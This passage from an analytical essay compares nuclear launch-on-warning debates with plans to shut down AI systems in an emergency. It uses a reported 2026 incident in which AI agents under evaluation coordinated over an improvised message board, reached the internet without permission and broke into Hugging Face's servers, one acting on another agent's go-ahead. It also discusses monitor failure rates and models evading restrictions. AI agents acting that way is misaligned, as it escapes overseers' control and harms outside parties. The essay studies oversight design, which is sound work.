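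When the responders are in doubt, the default is to stop. A president in doubt about a missile warning would, one hopes, hold fire. Both can be right because a mistaken launch does far more harm than a mistaken pause. The previous section's threshold for acting early was F/(F + W), where F is the harm from a false alarm and W is the harm from waiting. A needless pause wastes some computing time and delays some research. If failing to pause during a real breach would do 100 times as much harm (an invented figure), pausing makes sense whenever the chance that the alarm is real is above about 1%.

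The default still depends on somebody responding, because OpenAI only expects the teams to pause, and a team that misses its page can't pause anything. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company is building a way to terminate evaluations, its tests of models, if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. That would work much like Winnefeld's delayed order, in which the action goes ahead unless somebody cancels it.

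OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Software would stop the activity, and people would review the decision afterwards. In August the company was still working out which behaviours should trigger which response, and who could approve a restart.

In at least one AI product, software already acts before a person does. OpenAI has described a monitor that follows all of a model's actions in a session and can pause the session if the model appears to be bypassing a restriction. If the alarm was false, the user can let the model continue. Pausing one session does little harm and is easy to reverse, so there is little reason to ask a person first.

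Pausing a company's research is much more expensive. After the incident, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The 30-minute rule applies only to evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more powerful Astra models, the monitoring covers all use of tools.

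Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. When its monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, it can delay risky actions and alert people. Axios also notes that no single button can turn off AI. A company can switch off individual servers, but a powerful system runs on many computers at once.

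### Orders from a government

Governments could instead reserve the decision for an official. The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

The secretary of homeland security would hold the power, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, then determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary could then order the company to take proportionate action, such as cutting off users or shutting the AI system down. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm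 that it had carried out the order.

A covered incident could be any of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct the developer or operator did not intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

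The last item is much broader than the definition Gruetzemacher uses, since control need not be hard to regain. An AI system that pursued the wrong goal for an afternoon could qualify. The bill is stricter about timing, because an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened, not just a credible risk of one. Homeland security officials would, however, have to consider requiring companies to prepare graduated responses to such risks. But some covered incidents, such as concealment, might come well before any serious damage.

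The order would take effect at once. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no deadline for consulting the other two officials.

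The bill also has limits that would matter in an emergency like the one in July. It covers only AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such a system to others. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to find a system's flaws). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which could leave the question to be settled during an emergency.

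The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. If it became law, the department would have 90 days to write the rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems.

The European Union already has a related but slower power. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, may first open a structured dialogue with the company. Providers that don't comply can be fined. The procedure suits a model found to be too dangerous to sell,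 but it would probably be too slow for one that was breaking into other companies' computers at that moment.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, a campaign group that worked with him on it, the amendment would let ministers make regulations giving a secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an AI security or operational emergency. The amendment would not itself create these powers. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* described the intended trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

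Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it compromised national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September 2026. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model was available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

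That is a good argument against relying on a British shutdown to stop an AI system running in several countries. It is weaker if the system runs only in a British data centre, or if the purpose is to protect British hospitals for a few hours while other governments act. In October the government proposed its own clause, which would help it learn how AI security incidents happen. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The government seems to prefer investigating incidents to having the power to stop them.

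These plans differ sharply in their default action.

| Plan | Who can stop the AI system | What has to happen first | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers | A machine | Activity passes a preset limit | The system stops |
| OpenAI's August rule | Safety, security and research staff | Staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | The activity continues until OpenAI's planned automatic cut-off is ready |
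| AI Kill Switch Act | US secretary of homeland security | A covered incident, and consultation with two other officials | The system keeps running |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission judges a request necessary and appropriate | The model stays on the market |
| Sobel's amendment | A British secretary of state | New regulations, then an AI emergency | The data centre keeps running |

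All three government plans leave the system running if officials do nothing. This protects the public from a needless shutdown, but it gives an AI system, or anyone using one for an attack, a reason to delay or confuse the officials.

### Making the decision matter less

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies lacked much of what they would need to decide quickly. They had no common framework for analysing a loss of control and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders.

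They mostly recommend settling things in advance. Governments and companies would agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers would write procedures for passing a concern up the chain of command, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". Choosing the criteria will be harder than it was for the RAND authors who wanted criteria for launch on warning in 1975, because they could count warheads and there is no agreed unit for an AI loss of control.

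Gruetzemacher's framework also includes preparations that would make the emergency, or the response to it, less harmful. Governments could require autonomous machines to have hardware that accepts only properly authorised commands, and could give people physical controls for shutting down energy systems quickly. An AI system that got loose could then take over less. Governments could also stockpile food and medicine and install backup power, so that an emergency shutdown would hurt fewer people.

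These measures would affect the decision in opposite directions. Suppose the harm from waiting (W) equals the harm from a mistaken shutdown (F), so officials should act once there is a 50% chance that the alarm is real. If safer infrastructure halved W, they could wait until the chance reached 67%. If backup supplies halved F, they should act at 33%. Blair proposed forces that could survive an attack because he wanted to make waiting safer. Gruetzemacher wants that too, but also hopes that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable.

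Gruetzemacher also argues that strong preparations could deter an AI system from trying to take control, because it would be less sure of success. This resembles the hope that Soviet planners would not attack silos that might be empty. Such deterrence requires that the AI system know about the preparations and weigh its chances, and there is not yet any evidence comparable to the remarks of Soviet officials to suggest how one would react.

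The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips work only with a valid authorisation, Axios reports. If the authorisation had to be renewed regularly, an AI system that escaped would eventually lose its computing power even if nobody noticed the escape. The chips would need protection against tampering, and countries with access to them would have to coordinate to ensure that all cutting-edge chips had the feature.

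### How much time there was in July

Each of these plans makes an assumption about how long people will have to decide. The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case so far, and OpenAI's technical report includes enough dates to work out how much time its staff had.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on an improvised message board | 60 before |
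| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees some of this activity | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to take the affected service offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 3 before |
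| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | 5 after |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that all work using the main model's family has stopped | 12 after |
| 29 July | Staff shut down one more version that they had since found | 18 after |

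People at OpenAI saw warning signs more than six weeks before the breach. Even counting from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, there were about three days to act, whereas a president facing a missile attack might have 11 minutes.

OpenAI's staff lost most of that time because the people who saw the signs did not grasp how serious they were, or did not tell those who could act. On 27 June the responders correctly traced the alert to agents using the message board during an evaluation, and decided the evaluation could continue. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for responding to the next alert did not know that the message board existed or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. They fixed the problem they could see, and the evaluations resumed two days later.

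On 27 June the responders apparently asked whether the activity was serious enough to stop the evaluation. Under the August rule they would have had to ask whether the alarm was false, and it wasn't. If the software had classed the alert as severe, they should have paused the evaluation two weeks before the breach.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. After the 30 minutes for checking, the company would have had over 23 hours to stop them. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to get better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records, and a monitor does better on an incident its designers have already studied.

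Carrying out the decision also took time. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation soon after it started investigating the 19 July alert, but it took four days to report that it had stopped all work with that family of models, and six more to shut down the version it had missed. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the missile crews' disputed 11 minutes. A rule that gives people 30 minutes to decide is much less useful if the shutdown takes ten days. OpenAI is now building tools to halt evaluations across the whole company.

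### Whether the next one will be faster

Some of the July events moved much faster than the table suggests. At one point an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. On 19 July, the day of the alert, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters, so an hour's delay might have mattered there.

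Gruetzemacher thinks some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. AI systems could set off a chain reaction among themselves, similar to the "flash crashes" in which automated trading makes share prices collapse. A capable AI system could also escape, and people would have only a short time to identify and switch off the computers it depended on before it copied itself widely. Somani and colleagues similarly warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone detected the danger.

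No AI emergency on record has moved that fast, so the argument rests on what more capable systems could do. It is a reasonable argument. OpenAI expects attackers using AI to work faster and coordinate better than human ones, and says safeguards will have to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". But Gruetzemacher also describes a loss of control that takes years, as people come to depend on AI systems and forget how to manage without them. Neither a 30-minute rule nor a circuit breaker would help with that, because an alarm might never go off.

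Even in a fast emergency, automating the response saves only the time between the alarm and the decision. In July, that would have been half an hour under OpenAI's new rule. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came eight days after the breach, and an automatic shutdown triggered by that alert would have had the same delay. Better monitoring would have helped most in July, and faster shutdowns become valuable once detection takes minutes.

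A government order would come even later. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The agents' whole run lasted 11 days, from regaining internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July.

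## Whether a warning is reliable enough to act on

Any advance plan for an emergency depends on an alarm, and an alarm can be wrong. Harold Brown wanted an "unambiguous" warning before any launch, and William Odom doubted that the system could provide one. Both sides knew that launching on a false alarm would be a catastrophe, but they disagreed about how often false alarms would happen and how reliably officers would recognise them in the few minutes available.

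### What officials expected from the sensors

In 1960 Schelling imagined a radar mistaking a meteor for a missile. That October a new American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, triggering a report of a missile attack. Officers quickly recognised the mistake, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

By 1969 the White House had estimates of how often warning systems gave false alarms. Some opponents of missile defence wanted to protect the Minuteman missiles by launching them on warning instead, and the Nixon administration wanted to discredit the idea. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, prepared a paper for Kissinger to use with newspaper columnists. He wrote that half of the initial reports from over-the-horizon radar were false, so a disastrous mistake was a real possibility. But he expected the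 new warning satellites to produce perhaps one false alarm a year, and the National Security Archive notes that this figure shows why some people thought launch on warning could work.

Even a correct radar report did not mean an attack. The Soviet Union never attacked, so the other half of the reports must have described real launches that threatened nobody, presumably tests and space flights.

McDonnell Douglas' analysts were more confident in their 1971 study. They called the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system "negligible", and the chance of matching false alarms from two systems that measured different things "infinitesimal". But a year earlier, a Pentagon review panel thought that a president might not be certain an attack was in progress until nuclear explosions had confirmed it.

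Congress examined the record in 1980, after a series of false alerts. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, counted the emergency conferences that the command posts had held over 18 months.

| Type of conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
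| Missile display conference on a possible threat | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | The president and all senior officials | 0 |

Duty officers checked a possible threat to North America about twice a week. The satellites compared each heat source with recordings of earlier Soviet launches, but natural events could look similar. The Air Force could have made the satellites less sensitive, but they might then have missed a real launch.

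All four threat assessment conferences took place within eight months. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, lists a fifth on 6 June 1980, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, put the incident below that level. The four were caused by an old rocket body falling out of orbit, test data in a computer, a real Soviet missile exercise and a faulty chip, so none began with a satellite falsely detecting a launch. Lynn's estimate of one false alarm a year may have been right about the satellites, but it left out the other things that could go wrong.

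### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD falsely showed a mass missile attack, with more than 200 submarine missiles already on their way. The same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon's war room, because the screens there also took their data from NORAD's computers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that this agreement made a local fault look unlikely.

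Staff had been testing those computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation had somehow got into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

Brown, by then defence secretary, explained to President Carter how officers had disproved the warning, in a report attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Strategic Air Command and the war room also received data straight from some of the sensors, and within 60 seconds officers there noticed that the two sets of data didn't match. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine missiles. Officers in the threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's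 *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time from the appearance of the test data until NORAD was confident that there was no attack.

During those minutes ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. According to Brown's report, no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, write that bomber and missile crews went on higher alert. Brown's account is probably the better evidence because his report was secret and written within two weeks of the event, though he had a reason to reassure the president.

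Brown found the incident reassuring overall because people had overruled a computer, but the time they needed is less reassuring. If warning crews took three minutes to assess an attack by missiles from submarines close to the coast, a president might have about six minutes to decide. That would fall to three minutes if the crews took six, and to one if they took eight.

### 3 June 1980

The next serious false alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), describes sudden jumps to counts such as 200 and 2,000. Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

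The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and some time later the war room's screens showed submarine missiles. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

Ending the alert took longer. The duty officer in the war room called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But this type of conference required its own precautions, so the Pacific Command's flying command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that the alarm was false. It stayed in the air for several hours. The conference ended about half an hour after the first false missiles appeared.

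Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD's staff couldn't see what the other command posts were receiving. On 6 June engineers ran the computers in the same configuration to find the problem. It happened again, and the bomber crews restarted their engines.

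One of these false alarms may have come close to reaching Carter. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official, later wrote that Odom had woken Brzezinski at three in the morning with a report of about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated these calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The faulty chip would have produced a number like 2,200, which favours June, but not one like 250.

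If Gates's account is right, the officers at the screens could compare several sources of data, while Brzezinski, the president's adviser, had only what one caller told him by telephone. He believed it for a few minutes.

NORAD fixed the faults it had found. It changed the format of the test messages, installed a display of what it was sending, and moved software testing to a separate site. It had asked for a separate test computer before the November alert but had not got one for lack of money. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

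These repairs could prevent a repeat of the same failure, but not a new one. After the November alert, Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect a test computer without warning everyone first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) reports that in March a simulated missile was mistaken for a real one during a test at a new radar site, which was not yet in service. The June failures had yet another cause, and Brown then told Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction" might someday cause a false alert. Congress's auditors at the GAO found in 1985 that the false events had continued.

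### What two sensors can and can't rule out

The main protection against a false alarm is to check the satellites' heat readings against radar, since the two are unlikely to produce the same error at once.

In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported five incoming American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off unusual clouds. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the report because a real American attack would almost certainly have been much bigger. Petrov was right, but a different officer might have taken five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leaders. A second sensor would have been a better safeguard than Petrov's assumption about how Americans would attack.

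Comparing two sensors can't distinguish an attack from a harmless launch, because both would correctly report a missile. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during troop training. Early in a missile's flight, the warning system can only estimate a "fan" of places where it might land. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Watching for longer would settle where the missile would land, but it would use up the time that launch on warning needs. GAO's auditors thought false reports of this sort could happen again, since nobody could design a system to cover every exception.

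A fault can also enter the system after the sensors, as it did in November and June. When that happens, having two sensors helps only if officers can see the data from each one separately. In 1980 the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radar sent their data directly to all four main command posts. The radars that watched for intercontinental missiles sent theirs only to NORAD, which processed the data and passed on the results. An error in NORAD's computers could therefore have distorted the radar evidence of an intercontinental attack, and the other command posts could have checked it only against the satellite data.

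The two-sensor rule also has a drawback. An attacker who destroys the radars first, as Odom expected the Soviet Union to do, removes the second sensor. The president would then have to either accept a single sensor, giving up the safeguard when the evidence is most confusing, or risk never getting enough confirmation to launch.

### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate sensor's alarms can be nearly all false if real attacks are rare. Suppose there is one false alarm a year and one real attack every thousand years, and a real attack always triggers the alarm. Over a thousand years, there would be 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so about 0.1% of alarms would be real.

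Whether that is enough depends on the earlier threshold, F/(F + W), where F is the harm from acting on a false alarm and W is the harm from ignoring a real one. If a country's submarines would survive an attack, F might be 100 and W only 1, so acting would be justified only if the warning were at least about 99% likely to be real.

The second sensor would have to raise the probability from 0.1% to 99%. How much it can raise it depends on how often it wrongly confirms the first sensor's false alarms. The table uses the same invented rates and assumes that the second sensor always detects a real attack.

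| Share of false alarms that the second sensor wrongly confirms | Chance that an alarm from both sensors is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

On these figures, the second sensor has to correctly dismiss 99,999 of every 100,000 false alarms. McDonnell Douglas' analysts would probably have said that it did, because the two sensors measure different things. But a shared computer, a training exercise or a real test launch can mislead both at once, and if that happened in even one false alarm in 10,000, the probability would stay below the threshold. Nobody could confirm such a low error rate from experience, since at one false alarm a year it would take 100,000 years to see 100,000 of them.

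A crisis can make an alarm much more likely to be real. Suppose the chance of an attack during one tense week rose to 1%, while false alarms still came once a year on average. An alarm from a single sensor that week would have a 34% chance of being real, compared with 0.1% in normal times. Officers would be right to take it more seriously, but a false alarm would also be much more dangerous. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied the 1979 and 1980 alerts, argued that the results could have been worse if the alerts had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. The calm at the time may have helped officers dismiss those alarms so quickly.

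### What the deterrent has to be worth

The threshold leaves out deterrence, which needs a separate calculation. Suppose launch on warning lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 0.2% to 0.1%. It then prevents one attack every thousand years on average. If there is one false alarm a year, and an accidental war would be about as bad as an attack, the policy does more good than harm only if fewer than one false alarm in a thousand leads to a launch. With ten false alarms a year, the limit falls to one in ten thousand.

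Supporters can point out that no false alarm has ever led to a launch. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alerts had brought the United States close to nuclear war, arguing that people had judged the data correctly at every step and that only people could order any action. They also defended sending the bomber crews to their aircraft, since the crews would have had very little time to escape a real attack. Huessy, a defence consultant who supports keeping the silo missiles, uses their findings in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* to reject the claim that false warnings nearly caused a war.

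The record is too short to show whether the risk of an accidental launch is below 0.1% a year, the level at which launch on warning stops being worthwhile. The United States has had an option to launch under attack in its war plan for 47 years. If the risk had been 6% a year, the country would still have had about a one in twenty chance of avoiding an accidental launch over that period. The record therefore makes a risk above 6% unlikely, but 6% is 60 times the threshold. The record also can't show that launch on warning prevented an attack, since the Soviet Union might not have attacked even without the policy.

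The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far to trust the people and procedures. Brown trusted them and told Carter that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irreversible mistake. Sagan thought officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual to avoid admitting deeper problems in the system's design. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in November 1979 that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. Bruce Blair believed that safeguards had weakened once launch under attack became part of the war plan.

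The critics have the stronger argument. Officers handled the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 well, but those were easier to recognize as false. The satellites and radars showed no attack, and in June 1980 the missile counts made no sense. A false alarm from a satellite during a crisis, with a radar out of action, would be much harder to dismiss in six minutes, and there is no record of how officers would handle one.

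### Pausing an AI system

The threshold for pausing an AI system is far lower. If ignoring a real alarm does 1,000 times as much harm as pausing for a false one, the threshold is 0.1%, the same as the share of alarms that were real in the missile example. That evidence would be just enough to justify a pause, though far too weak to justify launching a missile.

The threshold rises as the response gets more disruptive. All the costs in this table are invented.

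| Action | Cost if the alarm is false (F) | Loss from ignoring a real alarm (M) | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one AI evaluation | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Pause all of a company's AI training | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Cut off a network that hospitals use | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Launch missiles on warning | 100 | 1 | 99% |

A company that paused one evaluation on weak evidence could use the pause to find out whether it needed to do more. The nearest nuclear equivalent was sending up bombers.

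OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June 2026, which was real, unlike the alerts at NORAD. Officers at NORAD had good reason to doubt their alarms, since all of them had been false, but engineers who are as sceptical of AI alarms will sometimes fail to act on a real one. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents got into an environment belonging to a Modal Labs customer and a user's account on another service, as well as Hugging Face.

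The practical problem with a low threshold is the number of pauses. Monitors also miss a lot of malicious behaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught about half of it, according to the company's own risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Real trouble appears to be rare. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for a later model, monitors found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

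Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches half of the harmful responses but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million responses, it would raise about 50 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. About 0.5% of the alarms would be real, which is above the 0.1% threshold, but acting on every alarm would mean about 10,000 needless pauses. Staff would probably start ignoring the alarms or switch the monitor off.

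Anthropic has dealt with the volume much as the nuclear command posts did, by checking in stages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, says that automated filtering leaves about 50 cases a week, or 2,600 a year, for researchers to examine by hand. If M is 1,000 times F, pausing in every case would be worthwhile if at least three a year were real.

AI companies can also use two kinds of evidence, as the missile warning system does. One monitor might read the model's written reasoning while another examines what the model did. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives, so a check on actions could catch what the first monitor misses.

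A president deciding whether to launch should want both sensors to report an attack, but a company deciding whether to pause a single AI evaluation should act if either monitor raises an alarm, and should want both to be clear before it restarts. If each monitor catches half of all trouble and their errors are unrelated, pausing on either alarm would catch 75%, while waiting for both would catch only 25%. The gain would be smaller if the monitors shared a weakness, for example because both were copies of the same AI model.

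## Whether authority given in advance stayed within its limits

Even with perfect warning, pre-delegation could go wrong if officers misunderstood their authority or passed it to people the president had never chosen. Eisenhower saw this danger. Burr reports that at the June 1958 meeting where Dulles predicted leaks, Eisenhower said that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. That December he insisted that an officer at the level of the Seventh Army's commander in Europe should not receive the authority without his specific approval.

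### What Ellsberg found in the Pacific

The main evidence that officers ignored this condition comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Around 1960 he was a RAND analyst on loan to the Office of Naval Research, studying how officers in the Pacific would react to an order to launch nuclear weapons. Admiral Harry Felt, the commander there, gave him wide access to the officers.

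Ellsberg concluded that Felt had passed his authority to the Seventh Fleet and officers there had passed it further down. In an interview republished as *U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017), he said that communications in the Pacific failed for part of every day. The Atlantic commander's instructions allowed him to assume that an attack had occurred once he had established that communications were impossible. If Felt's instructions had similar wording, an ordinary radio failure could have met part of the test for using nuclear weapons.

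Ellsberg's most detailed example is the American air base at Kunsan in South Korea. A major there commanded 12 planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. Together the bombs had nearly 900 times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. The major said he would send the planes up if he thought they were in danger. They were supposed to fly to a meeting point, circle, and come home unless they received an order to attack.

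In *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War* (Davies, 2017), Ellsberg described asking a major what the pilots would do if they heard nothing. The major thought most of them would come back, but said that if one went ahead, they might as well all go, because the war would have started. The pilots were supposed to return by default, but one circling in silence might conclude that the base no longer existed.

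Under Felt's own war plan, which his headquarters issued on 26 January 1961 (CINCPAC, 1961), an "operational commander" who thought his aircraft were unsafe on the ground could launch them before any order to attack. The aircraft were not to enter enemy territory, and none could fly beyond a set point without a properly authenticated order. The major may therefore have had permission to send his planes up, but the plan did not permit him to attack.

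The plan doesn't show whether Felt had passed on the president's authority. Eisenhower wanted each top commander to certify that nobody else had seen the instructions, so Felt could hardly have quoted them in a plan that had 207 copies. The major presumably had not read them. He may have inferred his authority from the war plan or from what other officers told him, and he had no way to check it. A company that authorises engineers to shut down an AI system can avoid this problem by showing them the rule and testing whether they understand it.

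### How good the evidence is

Ellsberg had copied his notes on nuclear planning and intended to publish them after the Pentagon Papers. His brother hid the copies in a rubbish dump, but a tropical storm scattered the dump in 1971 and the family never found them. His account therefore relies heavily on memory and on notes he wrote in the 1970s.

Part of his account has held up well. In November 1977 he told a news conference that he had seen Eisenhower's written authorisation to the Pacific commander, according to *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The earliest scholarly reference to the instructions that Burr could find appeared in 1983, and the government did not release the main documents until 1998 and 2001. Those documents confirmed that Eisenhower had given advance authority to his top commanders. In an interview with the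 National Security Archive, William Kaufmann, a strategist who advised the Pentagon, independently recalled arrangements for the head of Strategic Air Command to act if word could not get through.

The claim about lower-ranking officers has much less support. In 1977 Ellsberg said the major thought he could order his planes "into action" against targets in Russia and China, but in the 2017 interview the major would only have sent them to the meeting point. Ellsberg also wrote in *The Doomsday Machine Summary* that Eisenhower had authorised commanders to pass the authority down. This conflicts with the record of December 1958, unless Eisenhower later approved exceptions that are still secret.

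By contrast, during the Berlin crisis of 1961, a task force under General Partridge, the former air defence commander, found that units in Europe with nuclear weapons had orders not to fire without specific authority from the American commander there. They could not even make final preparations, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020).

| Officer | What the known rules allowed | Evidence that the officer had, or claimed, authority |
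|---|---|---|
| Head of a major command | Nuclear use in stated emergencies | Declassified instructions |
| Commander of a fleet or army | Nuclear use only if Eisenhower had approved that delegation | Ellsberg's account of the Seventh Fleet |
| Commander of an air base | Probably sending up threatened planes, which had to turn back without an order | Felt's war plan for the launch, and Ellsberg's account of a belief that went further |

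Ellsberg is probably right that some officers believed they could act alone, since he heard it from them directly and had nothing obvious to gain by inventing it. There is no proof that Felt had formally given them that authority.

### Why Kennedy kept the instructions

In Democracy Now!'s *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg said he had briefed Bundy on the delegation during Kennedy's first month in office, and that Bundy found it shocking. The State Department's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination* gives 30 January 1961, ten days after the inauguration, as the date of Bundy's memo warning Kennedy. The briefing may have prompted the memo, but nothing in the published record establishes this.

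Knight-Boyle reports that Bundy called the instructions "decisions-in-advance". Bundy was worried about a commander doing what the instructions allowed, not about a rogue officer.

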